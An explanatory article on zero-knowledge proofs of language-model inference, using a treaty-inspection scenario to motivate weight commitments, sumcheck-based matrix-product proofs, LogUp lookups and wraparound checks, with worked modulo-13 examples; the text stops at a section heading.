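# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference at frontier scale

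## What a proof of inference shows and why an AI inspector would need one

A proof of inference is a file that lets whoever checks it verify that a particular neural network, given a particular input, produced a particular output. (Inference means running a network after training.) The checker does not have to repeat the run or trust the computer that performed it. Some kinds of proof also hide the network's weights from the checker. These are the billions of numbers that are set in training and distinguish the network from others of the same design. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable inference and treats it separately from proofs that a set of weights came from a declared training procedure and proofs that a model's reported test score is genuine.

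### Two states and an inspector

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to limit the size of the AI models they train. Logs from A's data centres would show whether A has stayed within the limit, but they also contain trade secrets and customers' data, so A will not give them to B's officials. The two states instead agree to use an AI inspector, a named AI model that reads the logs and returns a verdict. The verdict consists of the model's reasoning and a conclusion of "compliant" or "not compliant". Two rival developers with a similar agreement would be in the same position.

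If A runs the inspector, B receives text from a computer it cannot see. A could have substituted a weaker model, added an instruction to the prompt, run the model twenty times and sent the one favourable answer, or typed the verdict by hand. If B runs the inspector, A cannot rule out the same kinds of cheating by B, and A has also had to give B its logs.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, proposed a similar arrangement in which a capable model acts as a trusted third party. Their simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing what they own. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is larger, the form of the inputs, and "first" and "second" as the only permitted outputs. Cryptography can solve this problem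 without a model. A model is useful for tasks that nobody can write down as an exact function, and reading a state's logs for signs of a breach is surely one of them. But the parties need to verify that the right model ran with the right prompt, and Shumailov and colleagues expected special hardware to make this possible. A proof of inference would verify it mathematically, though it would not improve the model's judgement.

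Customers of AI companies have a milder version of B's problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that they cannot tell whether the provider ran the advertised model at the advertised numerical precision, what hidden prompt it added, or how much reasoning it allowed. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with the output before it reaches the customer, and warns that the quality of a response is poor evidence of where it came from. This matters most to B, because a forged verdict would read like a real one.

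Before relying on the inspector, A and B would presumably spend months testing it on sample cases. But an outside evaluator of a hosted model cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one in service, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Unless something ties each later verdict to the weights that A and B tested, their tests provide little evidence that the verdict is reliable. Verification researchers have begun to discuss proofs for purposes like this. For example, *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists them among possible ways to check that computers run only permitted models.

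### The claim to be proved

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a description of a proof system for language models, writes the claim as a single equation:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here W stands for the weights, x for the input (the prompt and the evidence), r for the seed from which the run derives its random choices, and y for the output. F is the computation specified by the network's design. B holds a weight commitment C, a short value computed from the weights and published in advance, and does not need W itself. C binds its author to those weights because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same value. The full claim is that the weights behind C, on input x with seed r, gave output y.

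Each part of the claim prevents one kind of cheating. The commitment rules out substituting another model, including a copy of the right one with its weights rounded to fewer bits. The input must include everything the model processed. In Solberg's system, the verifier converts the text into tokens itself and requires the whole sequence. If the prover adds a hidden instruction at the front, the proof is for a different statement and the verifier rejects it.

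If A could choose the seed, it would try seeds until one gave "compliant". To prevent this, Sable computes the seed by hashing a random number from B together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings for random choice. Hashing reduces these inputs to a short, unpredictable fingerprint, so A learns the seed only once B has sent its number. A can still refuse to answer and ask for fresh numbers until it gets one that gives "compliant", so Solberg suggests counting the refusals. A and B could also avoid randomness by having the inspector always take its highest-scoring option, which requires no seed.

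The claim must include the rule for where the output stops. Otherwise, any opening part of a valid output would also count as valid, and A could shorten "compliant, except at the northern site" to "compliant".

A proof of inference does not show that the evidence the inspector read is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes computational integrity, the assurance that a program produced its stated output from its stated input, from data integrity, the assurance that the input came from its stated source. Even data from the stated source can be wrong. If A doctors its logs before the inspector reads them, running the inspector correctly on those logs still produces a valid proof.

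### What the proof gives each side

The prover runs the model and produces the proof, and the verifier checks the proof. As the model runs, the prover records all the intermediate values in a trace and builds the proof from it. By Solberg's count, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with some 32 billion weights, produces a trace of about 600 billion numbers when it processes a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). B would gain little from receiving the whole trace and checking it line by line, even if A were willing to show it.

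The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) defines the standard properties of such proofs in plain terms. These properties serve the two sides differently. Completeness protects A, because the verifier accepts a true claim if both sides follow the protocol. But it covers only runs that the proof system can express. Some inputs push an intermediate value in Sable outside its permitted range. Even an honest prover then has to stop, which would leave A unable to prove any verdict.

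Soundness protects B by ensuring that the verifier accepts a false claim with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does within the limits of feasible computation. Solberg puts the error of Sable's underlying protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. That figure assumes the verifier sends random questions and the prover answers them. In practical systems, the prover instead derives each question by hashing everything it has written so far. A dishonest A could then privately try many variations of a false proof until it got questions it could answer, and its chance of success grows in proportion to the number of hashes it computes. After 2⁶⁰ hashes, roughly a billion billion, the bound would be 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion, which B could still accept.

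Zero knowledge also protects A, because the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Some proofs of inference, including Sable's, lack this property. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of Sable's proofs could recover every weight of a closed model. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge.

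A succinct proof is small and quick to check compared with the run, so B can check it without a data centre of its own. A proof that is succinct, hides the prover's secrets and requires no exchange of messages with the prover is called a zkSNARK. FlashProve, the Anthropic prototype that brought proofs to a model of 400 billion parameters (weights) in November 2026, produces zkSNARKs, and Pogorelec reports that checking one takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Because no exchange is needed, A can send the same file to B, to a third state or to a tribunal years later.

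### Three secrets

The inspector's weights, A's evidence and the inspector's reasoning may each need to stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof hides information only from the verifier. The prover runs the model and sees everything, so what a proof can protect depends on who runs the inspector.

The easiest arrangement for A is to run a model with public weights on its own machines. B can compute the commitment to the weights itself, and A's evidence stays on A's machines. But B can no longer read the input to check that A added nothing, so the claim must also identify the evidence by a commitment. It becomes a claim that the input was the agreed prompt followed by the logs with a given fingerprint. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the inspected party hands over signed hashes of its evidence and keeps the originals for later examination, which would stop A from choosing its logs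 after hearing the question.

The reasoning then has to stay hidden too. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and reasoning about A's logs will quote them. If A withholds it, B gets only the verdict and a proof. B would still know that the reasoning took place as agreed, since a proof can cover text that the verifier never sees. Song's design, for example, keeps both the hidden prompt and the hidden reasoning from the client. But B couldn't read the reasoning to judge whether it is sound. That is a serious loss for a state that may have to act on "not compliant" or accept "compliant", and cryptography can't fix it. The two sides could agree on a short public summary, but it might reveal some of what the logs contain.

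If a company in B built the inspector and will not publish the weights, the company must run the model itself. This is the usual commercial setting that Peng and colleagues describe, where both sides see the input and the answer and only the weights are hidden. A can check the verdict, but it must first send its logs to the company, and it cannot recompute the commitment from the weights. It could, though, ask for proofs of the inspector's answers to test questions of A's choosing, all under the same commitment, and so learn that the model it tested is the same one that judged its logs.

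If the company insists on secret weights and A insists on secret logs, neither can produce the proof alone. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) gives a definition for such cases, which goes back to Ozdemir and Boneh, in which several provers, each with a private input, produce one proof together. Colluding provers, up to an agreed number, learn nothing about the others' inputs except that all the inputs together are valid. The provers run the proving algorithm under secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other. The inspector would also have to run under multi-party computation, because the proof requires a trace of its inference and neither party can see both the weights and the logs. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of multi-party computation as high by itself, and here it would be added to the overhead of proving.

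If nothing is secret, B can rerun the inspector. But a proof still saves B that computation and helps persuade outsiders who can't run a large model.

Hardware attestation offers much of the same assurance. The processor signs a certificate of exactly which code it is running, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. B therefore has to trust the chip maker's keys and the physical security of a machine in A's building. A proof instead relies on mathematical assumptions and correct software, which A and B can examine without first agreeing on whose chips to trust.

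### The computation inside a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, turns each token into a row of numbers, and sends the rows through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B has 152,064 vocabulary entries, 5,120 numbers per row and 64 layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. The model then either picks the entry with the highest score or draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

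Each layer has two parts. Attention lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Both consist mainly of matrix products, in which the model multiplies a row of numbers by a large table of weights. Every MLP in Qwen2.5-32B has three tables of 5,120 by 27,648 numbers. Over 64 layers, these tables contain about 27 billion weights, which is most of the model. The model also performs non-linear steps between the matrix products. Softmax turns a list of scores into fractions that sum to 1, normalization rescales a row of numbers to a standard size, and an activation function applies a fixed non-linear function to each number. These steps are a small part of the arithmetic but account for much of the difficulty of proving inference, because proof systems work in a finite field (the whole numbers modulo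 a prime), which directly supports addition and multiplication but not exponentials.

A mixture-of-experts model splits the MLP in each layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another of Solberg's test models, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, whose inference FlashProve was built to prove, has 400 billion parameters in total, but a single token uses only about 17 billion, called the active parameters. The commitment has to cover all the parameters, while the matrix products for each token involve only the active ones.

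A model writing text needs a forward pass for each new token, and each pass has to wait for the one before. The prover already has the full text, so it can put the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass. Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the scores are the same as they were during writing. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the last token is never an input to the model. If the prompt is 4,000 tokens of logs and the answer is a 97-token verdict, the proof has to cover one forward pass over 4,096 positions, plus 97 checks that the model chose each token by the agreed rule.

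### What A and B would ask of a proof system

The inspector must be capable enough to read logs that a state has had time to arrange, so A and B would ask how large a model the prover can handle. They would also ask how long a text it can handle, because real logs run far beyond 4,000 tokens. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so its share of the work grows with the length of the text, reaching about half at 16,384 tokens in Sable. They would also ask about the proving overhead, which is the compute for the proof divided by the compute for the run itself. Solberg and Pogorelec report overheads between about 40 and 95 for their respective systems, which may be tolerable for one verdict a month but far too high for a thousand a day.

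Fidelity is easier to overlook. F has to be an exact function on integers, but models ordinarily run in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary between runs. The proof therefore applies to an integer model made from the original. If that integer model judges some cases differently, and A and B tested only the original, they will have a valid proof about an inspector they never tested. A will also want to know, before it gives any inspector access to its logs, exactly what someone in B could work out from the proofs, including someone who keeps all of them for years.

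## Proving matrix products with the sumcheck protocol

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a language model, yet they are now among the parts of a run that take the least computation to prove. Early proof systems treated them like any other computation, which limited those systems to small networks. The sumcheck protocol, an older idea from complexity theory, made larger networks feasible.

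### From a computation to equations

To prove a run, the prover first expresses it as equations over a finite field, a step called arithmetization. Each sum or product in this field is reduced to its remainder after division by a prime p. If p is 13, for example, 9 + 7 = 3. The number 9 is also −4, because 9 + 4 = 0, and dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 8, because 5 × 8 = 1.

The usual next step is to write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two field elements. Peng and colleagues set up the circuit so that it outputs zero exactly when the claim is true, for example by subtracting the stated answer from the computed one. Many general-purpose proof systems then need one constraint for each multiplication gate, an equation requiring that the left input times the right input equals the output. Additions need no constraints of their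 own, because an input to a multiplication gate can be a sum of earlier values.

An equation can hold modulo p without holding between ordinary integers. Modulo 13, for example, 6 and 19 are equal, so a prover could report 19 when the true answer is 6. Solberg rules this out in Sable by bounding every quantity. The largest sums in Sable's matrix products have 2¹⁵ terms, each a product of two 8-bit integers, and stay below 2²⁹, while the prime is about 2³¹.

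Using one constraint per multiplication is impractical for a large neural network. For each token, Qwen2.5-32B multiplies by nearly all of its 32 billion weights, so a text of 4,096 tokens requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Storing the results at four bytes each would take about 500 terabytes, before any cryptography. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, predicted that as provers became faster, they would run out of memory long before they ran out of time.

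### The first provers for neural networks

The first systems spelled out matrix products in circuits despite this overhead. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) traces the early work to Groth16, a general-purpose proof system from 2016, and to optimizations for particular kinds of network. EZKL, an open-source toolkit, and then Kang and colleagues in 2022 moved to Halo2, a newer system from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Halo2 lays a computation out as a large table and lets the designer choose which equations the rows must satisfy, so a row can do more than one multiplication. ZKML, another compiler for Halo2, searches for an efficient layout for a trained model. With these compilers, users don't have to write circuits by hand, but a circuit that spells out a matrix product still grows with the number of multiplications.

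In January 2023, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) at Modulus Labs, a company that built proofs for machine learning, wrote *The Cost of Intelligence*. They compared six proof systems (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN) on the same set of multilayer perceptrons. They measured how proving time and memory grew as the networks became larger and deeper, and called for a prover designed for the task. The paper reached ePrint, the cryptographers' preprint server, only in 2026, so the limits it records are almost four years older than its date there suggests.

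*Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, by Li, Liang and Dong, cites another figure from that period, 90 hours to prove a single word from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 97-token verdict one token at a time would have taken about a year.

zkCNN took a different route. Its target was convolutional networks, which slide small tables of weights across an image, and it proved the convolutions with sumcheck in time proportional to their size. Later systems carried the approach over to language models, and by Li and colleagues' account one of them, zkLLM, proved inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters in 1 to 15 minutes.

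### Freivalds' check

Sumcheck helps because checking a matrix product is much easier than computing one. Let X be a matrix of activations (the intermediate numbers in a run), with one row for each position in the text. Let W be a matrix of weights, and let Y be the matrix the prover claims equals XW. For n × n matrices, computing Y by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications.

In 1977 Freivalds found a check that takes about 3n² multiplications. The verifier picks a random list q of n field elements, multiplies W by q, multiplies X by the result, and compares this second product with Y times q. At n = 5,120, this takes 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion.

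If Y is wrong anywhere, the check almost always fails. Suppose the wrong entry is in row 7, column 3. Once the verifier has chosen all of q except the third element, exactly one value of that element would make the error in row 7 cancel out. The verifier picks that value with probability 1/p.

But the verifier has to hold X, W and Y to do this. In a proof of inference, the weights may be secret, and nearly every X and Y is an intermediate table that the verifier never sees. The prover would have to send a large part of the trace to share them all. Thaler gives the example of a matrix that the prover squares k times in a row. Freivalds' check requires every intermediate square, while the sumcheck method needs only the first and last matrices and a few numbers for each step in between.

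### Turning a table into a polynomial

The sumcheck method works on polynomials, so it first needs a polynomial that encodes each table. For a 2 × 2 table Y, number the rows and columns 0 and 1 and define

Ỹ(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)·Y₀₀ + (1 − u)v·Y₀₁ + u(1 − v)·Y₁₀ + uv·Y₁₁

At u = 1, v = 0, every term vanishes except Y₁₀, and the other three corners work the same way. But u and v can also be any other field elements, where Ỹ mixes all four entries. Ỹ is the multilinear extension of Y. "Multilinear" means that no variable is raised to a power above one, and only one multilinear polynomial fits a given table.

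A larger table with n = 2^ℓ rows and n columns needs 2ℓ variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. Ỹ is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by one factor per digit of its row and column numbers. The factor is the digit's variable if the digit is 1, and one minus that variable if the digit is 0.

The extension is useful because it spreads out errors. If two tables differ in even one entry, their extensions differ almost everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree on at most a fraction D/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For Ỹ, D is at most 2ℓ. The verifier can therefore compare two large tables by comparing their extensions at a single random point.

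### The rounds of sumcheck

Thaler's method for matrix products rests on one identity:

Ỹ(u, v) = Σₖ X̃(u, k) · W̃(k, v)

Here k runs over the binary indices shared by the n columns of X and the n rows of W. When u and v are binary row and column indices, the identity is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in u and v, and a multilinear polynomial is determined by its values at binary points, so the identity holds at every other point too.

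The verifier picks u and v at random and computes Ỹ(u, v) from the claimed table. The prover then has to show that the sum on the right has this value. Write g(k) for the product inside the sum, which is a polynomial of degree 2 in each of the ℓ digits of k. The protocol removes one digit per round:

1. The prover replaces the first digit of k with an unknown z, adds up g over all values of the remaining digits, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁(z) of degree 2. Three numbers are enough to specify it.
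2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed sum and that the degree is at most 2. It then picks a random field element t₁ and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that the remaining sum, with the first digit fixed at t₁, equals g₁(t₁).
3. They repeat this for each remaining digit. After ℓ rounds there is no sum left, only the claim that X̃(u, t) · W̃(t, v) has a certain value, where t is the list of random elements t₁ to t_ℓ.

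Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented sumcheck. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, compares the exchange to a television detective questioning a suspect. A prover that starts with a false claim must send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one would fail the verifier's addition check. This commits the prover to the false polynomial's value at t₁, a point it could not predict. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so with probability at least 1 − 2/|F| this value is also false and the prover must send another false polynomial in the next round. If the claimed value is still false in the last round, the verifier can detect this by checking the value itself.

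With ℓ rounds and degree d, the chance that a false claim is accepted is at most ℓd/|F|. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives this bound as a theorem and also states that an honest prover always succeeds. For n = 8,192 there are 13 rounds of degree 2, so the bound is 26/|F|, and the choice of u and v adds another 26/|F|. In a field of about 2³¹ elements, a false product would pass with a chance of about one in 40 million. This is too weak when a dishonest prover can try many false proofs in private, so Solberg draws the random elements from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the chance to about 2⁻¹¹⁸. For a chain of a thousand such products, the chance of error would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

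### A product checked by hand

A 2 × 2 product modulo 13 is small enough to check in full. Let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their product Y has rows (4, 7) and (7, 6). The three extensions are:

X̃(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k − 3uk

W̃(k, v) = 2 − k − v + 3kv

Ỹ(u, v) = 4 + 3u + 3v − 4uv

The verifier picks u = 5 and v = 3. From the claimed Y it computes 4 + 15 + 9 − 60 = −32, which is 7 modulo 13. The honest prover now has to show that the sum over k is also 7. With u and v fixed, X̃(5, k) becomes 11 − k and W̃(k, 3) becomes 8k − 1. Their product is

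g(k) = 2 + 11k + 5k²

Only one digit has to be removed, so the protocol has a single round, in which the prover sends this polynomial. The verifier computes g(0) = 2 and g(1) = 5, which add up to 7 as required. It then picks t = 4 and computes g(4) = 9. From the tables, it works out X̃(5, 4) = 7 and W̃(4, 3) = 5. Their product is 35, which is 9 modulo 13. This matches g(4), so the verifier accepts.

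Suppose the prover changes the last entry of Y from 6 to 7. The extension of the false table at u = 5, v = 3 is then 9 instead of 7. The true g no longer passes, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so the prover needs another polynomial of degree 2 whose values there add up to 9. Its best choice agrees with g at two points, as 10 + 2k² does. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 10 and 12, which add up to 22, or 9 modulo 13. But when the verifier picks t = 4, the false polynomial gives 42, or 3 modulo 13, while the tables still give 9, so the verifier rejects.

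The lie would have succeeded if the verifier had picked t = 2 or t = 3, where the two polynomials agree, or u = 0 or v = 0, where the false entry has no effect on Ỹ. This prover succeeds about 28 percent of the time, which is within the general bound of 4/13, or about 31 percent. A field of 13 elements is too small to use in practice, but in Solberg's field the same prover would succeed with probability of about 4/2¹²⁴.

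The example also shows why the verifier checks the degree. Modulo 13, a polynomial of degree 12 can take any values at all 13 points. Without the check, the prover could send such a polynomial that matches g everywhere except at 0, where it gives 4 instead of 2. The sum would then be 9, and the false claim would pass for 12 of the 13 possible values of t.

### What the proof costs

The prover has to compute Y anyway to run the model, and it can do so in ordinary integers with the fastest method available. The proof adds only about n² field operations. Most of these fold X at u, which combines its rows into one row, and W at v, which combines its columns into one column. In the example, X folds to (11, 10) and W to (12, 7), and 11 × 12 + 10 × 7 = 202, which is again 7 modulo 13.

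This leaves a sum of products of corresponding entries in two lists of length n. After each round, the prover uses the verifier's random element to merge pairs of entries, which halves both lists. Li and colleagues count 6·2^ℓ − 10 multiplications, and as many additions, across all rounds. For n = 8,192, that is about 49,000 of each, which is negligible compared with the folding. According to *State of the Art Report*, sumcheck provers can also avoid the fast Fourier transform, a computationally intensive step in many other proof systems.

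Thaler timed the protocol on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. Multiplying them in ordinary integers took 2.17 seconds, and proving the product took another 0.03 seconds. When he doubled the side length, multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13. Multiplication time grew about eightfold and proving time about fourfold, consistent with n³ and n² scaling. The verifier took 0.67 seconds for the smaller matrices and 2.89 seconds for the larger ones, mostly because it had to read the tables.

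The matrices in a language model are rarely square. For a product XW, Solberg estimates that the proof takes roughly as many field operations as X and W have entries combined. In Qwen2.5-32B, a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix X is multiplied by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix W. Computing the product takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ multiplications, while proving it takes about 1.6 × 10⁸ field operations, some 3,600 times fewer.

This saving depends on having many positions in the text. With a single position, X has one row, so the product takes one multiplication per weight, and folding W takes just as many. A prover that proved each token separately as the model generated it would gain almost nothing from sumcheck. Sumcheck saves work only because the prover can run the full text through the model in a single pass.

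A field operation is also slower than an ordinary multiplication. In Thaler's test, multiplying the smaller matrices in the field took 9.11 seconds instead of 2.17, and operations in the large extension fields that keep the error small are slower still. *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* describes a prover that reduces this slowdown by doing most multiplications in the small field.

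### From one product to a whole network

At the end of the example, the verifier computed X̃(5, 4) and W̃(4, 3) from tables it held. In a real proof it holds neither table. For the weights, the prover opens the published commitment at the required point, so that commitment must be a polynomial commitment. The value of X̃ becomes the next claim to prove, since X is the output of an earlier step in the model.

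GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, is built on this idea. It starts from a claim about the output of a layered circuit and uses sumcheck to reduce it to a claim about the previous layer at a new random point. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches a claim about the input alone, which the verifier can check if it knows the input. The verifier receives only a few numbers per round, not the intermediate tables, so its work grows with the circuit's depth but only logarithmically with its size. Peng and colleagues think this is why so many proof systems for neural networks use sumcheck or GKR, since the networks are already layered.

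In a general circuit, GKR also has to account for which gates feed which, and this made the first versions slow. The original prover's time was polynomial in S, the number of gates. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced it to about S log S, and Thaler later made it proportional to S for circuits with regular wiring. Thaler's prover took less than ten times as long as a plain program for the same task, but it still had to process all n³ gates of a matrix product. In a proof of inference, the special sumcheck for matrix products can replace all those gates as one step of the larger proof.

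The chain branches when several products share an input. In Qwen2.5-32B, the first two tables of an MLP both multiply X, so the proof ends up with claims about X̃ at two points. Following both claims back would double the work, and further branches would double it again. In GKR, the prover instead sends the polynomial that X̃ forms along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches both claims, picks a random point on the line, and continues with only the claim at that point.

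### Where the cost goes

By a rough estimate, the products with weights account for little of the total proving time. A run of Qwen2.5-32B on a text of 16,384 tokens multiplies activations by weights about 5 × 10¹⁴ times. To prove those products, the prover folds some 32 billion weights and 45 billion activations, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ field operations. Even if each operation took a thousand times as long as a multiplication in the run, together they would take less time than the run itself. Yet Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the runs they cover.

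Proving matrix products even faster would therefore help only a little. Li and colleagues propose using models with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and a protocol in which the amount of work depends only on the nonzero weights. Their theoretical estimate is that proving could become 45 times faster. That gain applies to the linear layers, which are no longer the bottleneck in a system like Sable.

Most of the remaining work comes from steps between the products, such as rounding and softmax, that a chain of sumchecks cannot pass through directly. At each of these steps, the prover has to commit to additional values and show that they are correct, usually with a lookup argument, which proves that values appear in a fixed table. For the same text, Sable makes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups. Much of this comes from attention. Each layer has 40 attention heads, and across all 64 layers the heads compare about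 3.4 × 10¹¹ pairs of positions, each producing a score that must go through softmax.

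## Proving softmax, normalization and other non-linear steps

The steps between matrix products are hard to prove because the numbers in a finite field have no order. Modulo 13, 12 and −1 are the same element, so it makes no sense to ask whether 12 is larger than 3. Rounding a number and finding the largest in a list both depend on such comparisons. Dividing 7 by 2 modulo 13 gives 10 (because 2 × 10 = 20 ≡ 7), but a model needs 3.5 rounded to 4. Exponentials and square roots rarely come out as whole numbers, so they need rounding too.

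A polynomial can reproduce any of these functions on a finite set of inputs, but its degree is usually one less than the number of inputs. The exponential in Sable has 2²³ possible inputs, about 8 million, so a sumcheck prover would have to send polynomials of roughly that degree. Older systems instead split numbers into bits or imitated floating-point arithmetic with many small equations. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier design that needed thousands of equations to prove division and exponentiation.

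### Checking a result instead of computing it

The prover does much less work if it computes the result by ordinary means, adds it to the trace, and proves only that it is correct. Qu and colleagues call such a value advice. For example, the square root of 30 is about 5.48, which rounds to 5. The prover supplies z = 5 and shows that (2z − 1)² ≤ 4 × 30 < (2z + 1)², or 81 ≤ 120 < 121. Only z = 5 satisfies both inequalities among the whole numbers. The prover can use a similar pair of inequalities to prove that a division was rounded correctly.

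To prove an inequality, the prover uses a range check, which shows that a number lies between 0 and some limit. If the limit is 255, the prover shows that the number appears in a table listing 0 to 255. For an exponential, the table lists every permitted input next to its rounded output, and the prover shows that its input-output pair is one of the rows. A lookup argument can prove that the number or pair is in its table.

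### The LogUp identity

Suppose the prover has a long list of values a₁ to a_D and wants to show that all of them appear in a table with entries t₁ to t_N. It counts how often each table entry occurs in the list and calls these counts m₁ to m_N. LogUp, a lookup argument that Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, rests on the identity

1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_D) = m₁/(Z − t₁) + … + m_N/(Z − t_N)

where Z is a variable. If every value is in the table, collecting equal fractions on the left gives the right side. If some value a is not in the table, the left side contains fractions with the denominator Z − a and the right side contains none. Fractions with other denominators can't cancel them. To prove this, Solberg multiplies both sides by all the different denominators and then sets Z = a. Every term vanishes except the one for a, so the number of times a occurs would have to be zero.

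The name is short for "logarithmic derivative". Two lists contain the same values, each the same number of times, exactly when the product of (Z − a) over all values a is the same for both lists. Taking the derivative of the logarithm turns each product into a sum of fractions. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes proofs for models that score other models' answers, writes the identity in this form.

The verifier tests the identity at one random value of Z, which it picks after the prover has committed to the list and the counts. If the identity is false, clearing the denominators leaves a nonzero polynomial, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that this polynomial is zero at the chosen Z. For a table of pairs, the verifier also picks a random β, and each pair (u, v) becomes the single number u + βv.

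### A table with four entries

The table below lists the exponentials 8e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers, for x from 0 to 3. The third column combines each pair using β = 3, modulo 13. The last column shows how many times a prover uses each row if it needs the exponentials for inputs 0, 1 and 1.

| Input x | Output | Combined value | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
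| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The prover's list is 11, 10, 10. Suppose the verifier picks Z = 6. Modulo 13, 1/(6 − 11) is 5 and 1/(6 − 10) is 3. The sum over the list is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, and the sum over the table is 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims an output of 8 for one of the two inputs of 1. That pair becomes 1 + 3 × 8 = 25, or 12 modulo 13, which is not in the table. At Z = 6, the false list gives 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. A prover that knew Z in advance could change the counts to 1, 1, 2 and 0 to make the table side also give 10. But these counts work only at Z = 6. At Z = 7, the list gives 12 and the table gives 8, so the prover has to commit to the counts before it learns Z.

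A prover could also repeat the false pair 13 times. The 13 equal fractions add up to 13/(Z − 12), which is zero modulo 13, so the false pairs would have no effect on the sum. LogUp is therefore sound only for lists shorter than p. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens makes more than 300 times that many lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 726 chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

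Eagen and Haböck (2024) avoid this limit in another way, by generalizing what LogUp's counts mean. Soukhanov (2025), in *Logup*, describes a variant for small tables that doesn't have the limit.

The prover must also show that it added these fractions correctly. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. The fractions n₀/q₀ and n₁/q₁ combine into (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁), which takes only additions and multiplications, so GKR can prove the whole tree of sums. The prover then has to commit only to the values it looks up and the counts.

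Each extra bit of input doubles the size of a lookup table. Peng and colleagues describe a system that splits large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and looks up each piece separately. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) does something similar for operations on two 64-bit numbers, which would otherwise need a table of 2¹²⁸ rows. Sable mostly avoids splitting by keeping its numbers small, and its fixed tables total 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million.

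### Wraparound

A system that computes with whole numbers has to round repeatedly, because every multiplication makes the numbers longer. To divide x by 4 and round, the prover supplies a result c and shows that x + 2 − 4c lies between 0 and 3. For x = 7, the correct answer c = 2 gives 1. But if the proof uses arithmetic modulo p = 13, c = 5 gives 9 − 20 = −11, which equals 2 modulo 13, so the false answer 5 would also pass, as would 8 and 12. This error, where an equation holds only modulo p, is called wraparound. A second range check, showing that c itself lies between 0 and 3, leaves only the correct answer.

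The sums inside Sable's softmax can reach 2³⁰, about half its prime, which leaves even less margin than in its matrix products. Solberg therefore adds range checks until no equation in the system can wrap around the prime.

Before some lookups, Sable scales a small number up by a power of two. That number needs a limit, which is easy to overlook, because 130,050 × 2¹⁴ equals p + 32,767, which wraps around to 32,767 modulo p. Without the limit, a prover could pass off 32,767 as the scaled value and so normalize a row by the wrong factor. Solberg tested a forged proof that used a wrapped value in this step. The verifier rejected it, but accepted the same proof after Solberg removed the limit from both prover and verifier.

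zkLLM and zkGPT work with primes of around 2²⁵⁴, which leave ample room for any intermediate value. Each number then fills several machine words, so the arithmetic is much slower than in Sable, where it fits in one.

### One row of attention

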